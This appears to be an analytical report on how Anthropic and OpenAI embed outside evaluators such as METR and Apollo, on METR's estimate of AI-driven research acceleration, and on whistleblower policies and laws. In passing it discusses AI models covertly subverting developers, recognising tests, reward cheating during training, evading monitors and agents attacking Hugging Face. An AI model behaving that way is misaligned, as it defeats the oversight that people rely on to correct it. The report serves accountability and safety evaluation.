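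METR can publish its views on the level of risk, on incidents and on Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

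Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. In the first, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may dispute in public. METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access to similar publication rights. Most evaluators won't get these terms. The tiers let Anthropic get to know a new evaluator before trusting it with more, but a first-tier evaluator that hopes to move up has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

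SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent biological catastrophes, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Risk Report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said access alone is not enough and evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

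Accenture, the consulting company, is the most contested choice. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two had worked out what Accenture could see or how it would report. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to test models, try to break their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic pays for this work directly. But Accenture is also Anthropic's commercial partner. They announced the partnership in December 2025 and run a business group together, the kind of relationship that the evaluators' letter opposed.

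Anthropic's own rule is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might pass that test, since it is large enough to survive easily without Anthropic's fees. But a harsh report could damage a product that Accenture sells together with Anthropic, which is a conflict of interest even if Accenture could afford the loss. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. It would be easier to trust an arrangement in which Accenture helped Anthropic find faults and someone without the commercial tie reported on them to the public.

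### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. In an announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wrote that assessors would receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and discussions with the staff responsible. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during model training and internal use.

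Apollo is sending six people for four months. They are to judge four claims, in two stages:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

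This is a sensible way to divide the problem, because a reassuring answer to one question doesn't settle the others. For example, tests might find no subversion because the model recognised that it was being tested, and an absence of recorded attempts is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught one. For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. It can also run its own tests with OpenAI's tools and computing power.

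METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, so it is a likely place for a model to learn to cheat. METR can examine the model's recorded attempts and the alerts from OpenAI's monitors, and can run its own tests on versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI chose the run, but METR decides what to look for. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

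Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is correct, Goodfire was willing to give up a lot of money to stay independent, but its task is still closer to consulting than to auditing.

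### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

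The rule for what employees say is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

If an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor for a week to save computing power, Apollo could check the monitoring records and publish any gap it found. Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account if the records were missing. If OpenAI refused, readers might learn that the company had declined to confirm something relevant to its monitoring, but not what the engineer had said.

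The rule has some merit because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a report built on gossip would be unfair to the company and of little use to readers. An attestation also puts OpenAI on record, so it could face consequences if the statement proved false. But when documents are missing, the company under examination decides whether its own employee's account can appear. The request for an attestation may also help managers guess who talked. Staff have reason to worry about that. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

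Apollo could have guarded against gossip equally well by confirming what interviewees said with a second employee or by reporting it as unconfirmed, and either method would have left the decision with Apollo.

### Did the companies keep their pledges?

| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's first agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and architecture | Some of the resources its researchers use, depending on the assessment |
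| Choice of questions | METR controls its methods and criteria | Set topics; METR chooses priorities within one training run |
| Publication | METR needs no approval | Apollo publishes two reports; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance; METR can object publicly | Apollo may have to remove confidential evidence, but can explain the effect |
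| Funding | METR accepts no payment | METR accepts no payment; OpenAI has generally offered to pay its assessors |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof to publish what staff say |

Anthropic has come close to keeping its pledge, but with only one evaluator. METR doesn't have access to the architecture, which is a real exception to employee-like access, though it can do most of its work without it. Anthropic's right to redact also falls short of Amodei's phrase "without editorial control". Still, Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions, and METR can criticise the redactions in public. Anthropic has therefore given up much of the control that, according to Reuters, it was still seeking ten days before it announced these terms.

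A more practical objection is that the METR team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, though he would rather have the arrangement than not. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison was imperfect. Krell replied that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic, calling the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

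OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's pledge. Employee-level access would let an evaluator follow a worrying lead into another department or training run, but OpenAI has set the topics and is supplying what it thinks each one requires. Mowshowitz also concludes that the pledge hasn't been met, although he welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord requires much less, so a company can claim success under it while the stronger pledge is forgotten.

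OpenAI does call this a first phase, and the work is well targeted. Apollo had argued that outsiders need to see what happens during training, and OpenAI is showing METR the records of its largest reinforcement learning run. Narrow access to the right material could reveal more than broad access to the company. OpenAI could still fulfil the pledge by letting the assessors choose their next subject.

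Neither arrangement would be easy to sustain if a company turned against it. METR is in a better position than most evaluators because donors fund it, and it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it accepts access to models and free use of them, and even a well-funded evaluator needs the company to keep giving it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

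In August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reported on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI removed non-public information from the report, and the two groups changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that some of their judgements in drafting and redacting reflected a worry that developers might stop calling in outsiders after serious incidents. Banning developers from vetoing reports can't prevent evaluators from holding back voluntarily.

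### What METR found at Anthropic

The most revealing results so far come from a separate project at Anthropic, where METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work had begun well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was not part of it. The project is still a good example of what outsiders can learn with unusual access, and of how little of it they may be able to show.

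METR's project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw data on computing power, staff numbers and the performance of unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of the figure and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

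METR's estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores, which showed progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Someone who tested only public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

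METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls on the company's internal chat, in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Employees gave these estimates with little effort, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress within a year, but it changed its mind several times during the project and warned that it might have missed one.

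These results bear on Anthropic's promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to watch for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the public Risk Report understated the acceleration then under way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

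The doubling METR reported doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the company's policy measures progress against the pace of 2018–2024 and METR used a later baseline. METR also attributed part of the speed-up to causes other than AI. Still, Anthropic let an outsider publish a less favourable view of whether it had reached the threshold, a question the company would otherwise have judged alone.

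Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. A finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to use would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

### How much of the evidence should the public see?

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR wrote that the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an expert who read it might have reached a different conclusion.

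For this project Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than it announced for the embedded team. The redactions are therefore not evidence that it has broken its October terms. Even under those terms, a category such as training methods could be narrowly defined and still contain most of what an evaluator needs to explain its conclusion.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he thought Anthropic had made the right decision. He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. His argument deserves weight, even though it suits Anthropic, because research on how AI speeds up AI development is unusually easy for a competitor to use, much more so than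 a record of a skipped test.

Cotra (2026) had made the opposite case in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, speaking for herself and not for METR. She argued that talk of auditing and verification is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against settled rules. Developers cite alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. An evaluator's conclusion is therefore a judgement call, and the field can't develop proper standards if other researchers never see the evidence behind it.

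Alex Mallen of Redwood Research similarly told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. Better access would give an evaluator more evidence, but the evaluator would still have to decide how far to generalise from it.

Apollo's idea of publishing only the conclusion works best for simple factual claims, such as whether a developer trained its model on a particular kind of data. It works much less well for METR's estimate, which depends on how an expert weighs conflicting evidence. In such cases, Anthropic could let a second independent team read the full 100 pages under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it agrees with METR. Competitors would learn no more than they do now, and the public would no longer have to rely on a single evaluator's reading of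 evidence it can't see.

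## What do company policies promise employees who raise concerns?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies to protect staff who raise concerns. OpenAI wrote its first one after a scandal over contracts that kept former employees quiet. Such protection also matters for outside audits, because auditors such as METR and Apollo can learn little from interviewing people who fear for their jobs.

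### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper wrote that the equity was "likely worth millions of dollars" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

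Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had left that spring without signing because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he couldn't speak entirely freely.

Sam Altman apologised within days. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then obtained company documents that both men had signed. One letter, which Hasnain quotes from Vox's report, required leavers to sign a release within 60 days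 "in order to retain such Units". Altman may not have read everything he signed, but the wording of that letter, which Kwon signed, is hard to misunderstand.

OpenAI says it never took anyone's equity, but the threat to take it could work without being carried out, because people who signed and stayed silent kept their equity. The agreements lowered the chance, discussed in the first section, that someone would expose a broken promise. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders couldn't know that some potential critics had agreed to keep quiet.

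OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the standard agreement. According to *OpenAI Fallout*, an article on the forum LessWrong, Bloomberg confirmed that the release covered one-directional agreements, in which only the employee promises not to criticise. The article questioned whether every former employee had received the message, since anyone still bound by an agreement couldn't say so.

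Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. That October, the company updated its Responsible Scaling Policy to promise not to use such terms in a way that would discourage anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

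### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four still there signed anonymously. The signatories argued that companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little duty to tell anyone. They said ordinary whistleblower law didn't help enough, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

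They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
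4. Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the most demanding, but the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it before going public. A company whose staff trusted its process would therefore usually hear about a problem before the press did.

The letter contained no dramatic revelations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer added that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges were so thin. Readers could not tell whether the signatories were holding something back or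 had little more to reveal.

In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before taking a concern to a regulator. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent such reports, and in October it published its first policy on raising concerns, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) recounts.

### How OpenAI sorts a complaint

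The current version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is dated 12 January and is 13 pages long, ten more than the first. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI distinguishes complaints about misconduct, which mainly means breaking the law or a company policy, from AI safety concerns, which are good-faith worries that its technology could harm customers, other people or society.

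| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, leaks, intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, gaps in testing, weak safeguards |
| Where to start | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the anonymous line | Ordinary discussion at work, then Compliance or the anonymous line |
| What OpenAI tries to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
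| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as a target | No target |
| Update | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | No target |
| Who settles it | An investigator, who agrees the outcome with a manager | Compliance and subject experts, who may involve senior leaders or a board committee |

OpenAI's anonymous reporting channel, the Integrity Line, has existed since April 2024. The company says it can't use the line's metadata to identify someone who files a report, and that Compliance can exchange messages with them while they stay anonymous.

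OpenAI states that its review of a safety concern is not "a formal investigation". There is a reasonable argument for this when the concern is a matter of judgment. Two careful researchers can disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough without either having done anything wrong, and a quick review by people who understand the subject may do more good than trying to find someone at fault. But OpenAI's examples also include whether the company complied with the Preparedness Framework, which is often a question of fact that an investigator with access to documents could settle.

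OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, to include dismissal, demotion, harassment and quieter treatment such as a pattern of isolating someone because they raised a concern. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Employers need to be able to criticise poor work by someone who has complained, but they can also easily use a bad performance review to punish that person, and the policy has no test for telling fair criticism from retaliation.

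An employee can also get into trouble over how she raises a concern. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include mishandling restricted data, using unauthorised communication channels and taking documents outside the company's systems, unless the law protects this. An engineer who copied a test log to her own laptop as evidence might be investigated while Compliance gave her complaint only an informal review.

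OpenAI's policy lets staff report concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first. These authorities include Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and any other public body that enforces the law or has legal authority to receive reports. The policy also links to the California attorney general's whistleblower page and mentions reports about potentially catastrophic safety problems. The company promises not to retaliate against anyone who acts in good faith, which requires a reasonable belief but not proof.

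The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who speak out about AI companies, had criticised the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy on raising concerns and discussed its findings with the company. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive policy of its kind from any frontier developer. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already been revising the policy, so AIWI may not have caused these improvements.

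AIWI still found no way to appeal and no assurance that the Compliance team is independent of executives. It also questioned whether an employee could enforce the promises. Most American technology companies employ people at will, meaning they can dismiss someone for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. Unless a policy clearly creates contractual rights, an employee may have only the protection that statutes provide.

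### Anthropic's policy on its own safety rules

Anthropic's policy, which first appeared in December 2025, covers only suspected noncompliance with the RSP. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that the company handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. The policy is meant for employees and board members, though it also seems to let research partners and evaluation organisations make reports.

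Formal reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the RSP. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, it goes to Anthropic's president. Employees can report anonymously through a website run by an outside company. Anyone can open the site, so employees can use it from a personal device or after leaving the company, and they can return with a password to add documents or answer questions.

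The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy lets employees raise concerns informally as well as formally, and it provides for quarterly updates to the board. Anthropic may issue a public notice but doesn't have to. Some passages in the published copy are redacted, so someone deciding whether to take a job there can't tell how much the missing text matters.

Anthropic's list of protected activities may be more useful to an employee than a general promise against retaliation. AIWI observed that the December version described raising RSP concerns internally as legally protected. If that is right, an employee punished for raising them could invoke the law as well as the company's promise. But AIWI couldn't tell which law Anthropic had in mind, and an employee would want to know that before relying on the protection.

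The policy's narrow scope matters more since version 3.0 of the RSP turned some of Anthropic's obligations into recommendations for the industry. An employee can't report noncompliance with a recommendation, so the policy now protects complaints about fewer things, even if its wording hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, a page on its website, also mentions an internal forum for suggesting safety improvements and an emergency system for reporting harmful uses of its products. Employees could reasonably use the forum to discuss an abandoned goal, but it is a poor place to accuse a senior colleague.

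### One report under both policies

Suppose an engineer learns on Monday that her company will release a new model on Friday. The release checklist marks a required test of the model's hacking skills as complete, but the only results in the log come from an older version. Her manager says the two versions are nearly identical.

At OpenAI, the engineer has already tried ordinary discussion, so she writes to the Integrity Line. Compliance has to decide what kind of complaint this is. If someone ticked the box knowing that nobody had run the test, it looks like an intentional breach of policy, which is misconduct. If the manager honestly thought the old results were enough, it looks like noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI lists as a safety concern. She can't tell from the log what anyone intended. If OpenAI's published framework requires the test, skipping it may also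 break California's SB 53, which would make it misconduct regardless of the manager's intent. OpenAI gives no rule for a complaint that fits both descriptions.

If Compliance treats the engineer's concern as a report of misconduct, she should get an acknowledgement by Wednesday. The company checks that the investigator has no conflict of interest. The investigator then collects documents, interviews those involved and discusses the findings with a manager. The engineer should hear something within 30 days. But the company could release the model on Friday, because the policy doesn't require it to delay a release during an investigation.

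The same report might have more effect that week if it were treated as a safety concern. Compliance would ask experts whether the people approving the release knew that the results came from an older version. If the approvers didn't know, Compliance could take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group or to the board's safety committee, which can halt the release. If they did know, Compliance could conclude that the right people had made the decision and close the case. The policy doesn't give the engineer the right to put her argument to the committee herself.

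At Anthropic the engineer could raise the matter informally or use the outside website, where she could upload the log and answer questions without giving her name. She would first need to check that the RSP requires the test. If the test appeared only on her team's checklist, the published policy might not cover her. The report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If he had approved the release without the test, it should go to the president instead, but a junior engineer may not know who approved the release.

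Anthropic's directors might hear about the case in their next quarterly update. By then, the model could have been in public use for nearly three months. Even if the officer agreed that the company had broken its policy, Anthropic could decide not to tell the public.

Suppose the engineer at OpenAI receives a poor performance review some weeks later. OpenAI says it may check on people 30 to 45 days after closing certain kinds of cases, such as those about harassment or retaliation, but its examples don't include cases about skipped tests. She could file a new complaint alleging retaliation. To succeed, she would have to show that the review was connected to her first report. That would be especially hard if she had reported anonymously, because her manager could say he hadn't known the report was hers.

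### Speaking to the press or an evaluator

The two companies have met some of the 2024 letter's requests, but have done much less to protect people who speak outside official channels.

| Request in the letter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism | Released former staff from one-directional agreements; some mutual ones remain | Promised not to use such terms to discourage safety concerns |
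| Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous line run by Compliance, which may inform the board; freedom to contact public authorities | Anonymous website; reports go to an executive, with quarterly board updates |
| Freedom to speak publicly | Not clearly protected outside the EU | Not clearly protected by the reporting policy |
| No retaliation for public disclosure after other routes fail | Protected in limited cases in the EU | Not clearly protected |

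OpenAI's policy treats European staff differently because EU law requires it. In EU countries where the company has at least 50 employees, a public disclosure may be protected in three situations: the person has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or going to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. These protections are close to the letter's fourth request. Under the same policy, an engineer in Dublin could therefore be protected for speaking to a journalist when a colleague in San Francisco would not be.

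The companies have a legitimate reason to restrict what staff tell the press. A journalist might publish technical details that help a rival or a hostile government, and publication can't be undone. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI (2026) cites national security to justify its continued ban on revealing trade secrets. The ban exempts protected disclosures, meaning reports that a law or policy shields from punishment. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

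That reason is much weaker when the listener is an embedded evaluator, who has already agreed to keep the company's secrets. Yet evaluators aren't among OpenAI's outside authorities, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee may not know whether answering an evaluator's question is part of her job or a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety researchers in October for mishandling sensitive information, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

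Anthropic encourages staff to speak openly with the METR team, which is helpful, but an employee who later fell out with her manager would be safer if the company's reporting policy also listed conversations with evaluators as protected. Both companies could do this in one sentence that names the evaluators and the subjects staff may discuss with them.

### What other developers publish

For the late-2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, asked developers about their policies. One question was whether each policy protected staff who went to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels failed. The answers show how hard it is to judge a policy from a company's description of it. OpenAI chose the most generous answer, "broadly protected", but the passage it cited covers only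 reports to government agencies.

Google said its policy was public and gave a link to its code of conduct, but added that it also had several internal policies on the subject. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Google DeepMind had no public policy. Google may still have strong rules. It reported that it acknowledges complaints within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff can go to regulators if it misses those deadlines. As described, these terms are better than what OpenAI has published, but outsiders can't read the policy to confirm them.

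xAI described a private policy that covers only violations of law, so it would exclude many of the risks in the 2024 letter. Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that the institute couldn't find. Alibaba's code of ethics tells staff to report breaches to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. The institute found no public policy from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped this part of the survey. These findings date from before Anthropic published its policy and before OpenAI revised its own in 2026.

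AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish their policies, with support from more than 35 signatories. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets, so a company loses nothing by publishing it. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

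In its comparison of six companies, AIWI credits OpenAI with a public policy. In June 2026 it still marked Anthropic "No", although it had welcomed the publication of Anthropic's partial policy six months earlier. The table may have been out of date, or the policy may not have met AIWI's standard, which expects a public policy to define which wrongdoing it covers, set timelines and state whether employees can enforce it.

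### Do the channels work?

None of the six companies in AIWI's comparison publishes regular data on what happens to people who use its reporting channels. AIWI wants them to publish how many complaints they receive, how many are anonymous, how many of the people who complain allege retaliation and how many later leave. Such reporting would not be unusual, since a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which AIWI cites, found that 54% published some statistics on whistleblowing.

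A company with no complaints may have no problems, or its employees may not trust it. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer rules. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat few complaints as good news.

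AIWI, a whistleblower group, interviewed and surveyed AI workers. Many didn't know or understand their company's procedure for raising concerns. One person wrote that asking about it "feels uncomfortable", and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. People who answer a whistleblower group's survey are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so the answers can't show how common these fears are. But they suggest that a ban on dismissing people for speaking up wouldn't reassure everyone.

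Data from other industries give employees some reason to be cautious about reporting concerns internally, but less than it first appears. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But most whistleblowers start inside the company, including about three-quarters of those who received SEC awards in 2021, so we would expect a high percentage even if internal reporting were no more dangerous than external reporting. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many people used each route without suffering retaliation, and AI companies don't publish those figures.

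Anthropic has gone furthest towards providing such evidence. It has promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews, and it once informally gave METR some information about how much staff used its reporting channel. AIWI has asked Anthropic to publish usage figures regularly. If the numbers are so small that publishing them might identify someone, Anthropic could combine several years of figures, or let METR check the cases and publish only the totals.

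## What protection does the law give people who speak up?

An employee whose company ignores her complaint or punishes her for making it has to rely on the law. But as the 2024 open letter noted, most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and a company can create a dangerous AI system without breaking any law.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. Suppose an employee had foreseen that the agents might break out of their test and had warned a federal agency. It is unclear whether any law would have protected her. Each federal protection for private-sector workers covers particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and a warning about a risky test may fit none of them. Federal law protects people who report a "substantial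 and specific danger" to the public only if they work for the government. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's also covers dangers to public health and safety.

### California's SB 53

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 gave employees of large AI developers more to report by making it illegal for those companies to depart from their own published frameworks or mislead people about catastrophic risk. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the AI law research institute LawAI, points out that employees are now legally protected when they correct their company's public claims about its framework, but only if they go to the authorities. A vague framework therefore weakens employees' protection, because they can't report a developer for violating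 it if its commitments are too loose to violate.

California's SB 53 gives narrower protection to people who report a danger that breaks no law. It protects only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. As elsewhere in SB 53, the possible harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (excluding any fall in the company's share price), and come from a single incident with one of the listed causes.

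A researcher can rarely calculate how many people a new model might hurt, so LawAI expects the threshold to deter people from reporting. The single-incident rule could also exclude a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate accidents. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't qualify as an autonomous one, however much damage it does. In the Hugging Face example, the employee would have needed good reason to think the agents could cause harm on this scale.

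It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. Critical safety incidents include some thefts of model weights, so the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or a court could limit it to the few people who assess catastrophic risks. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her job may not find out whether she is covered until after she has reported it.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" clearly includes members of Congress. The list also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, so an employee who confides in METR's team at Anthropic can't rely on this part of the law. The law also doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation.

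Large developers must provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. OpenAI's own policy, by contrast, sets no deadline for updates on safety concerns.

An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest worry but thin evidence could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and dismissed her. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to find out who used the channel.

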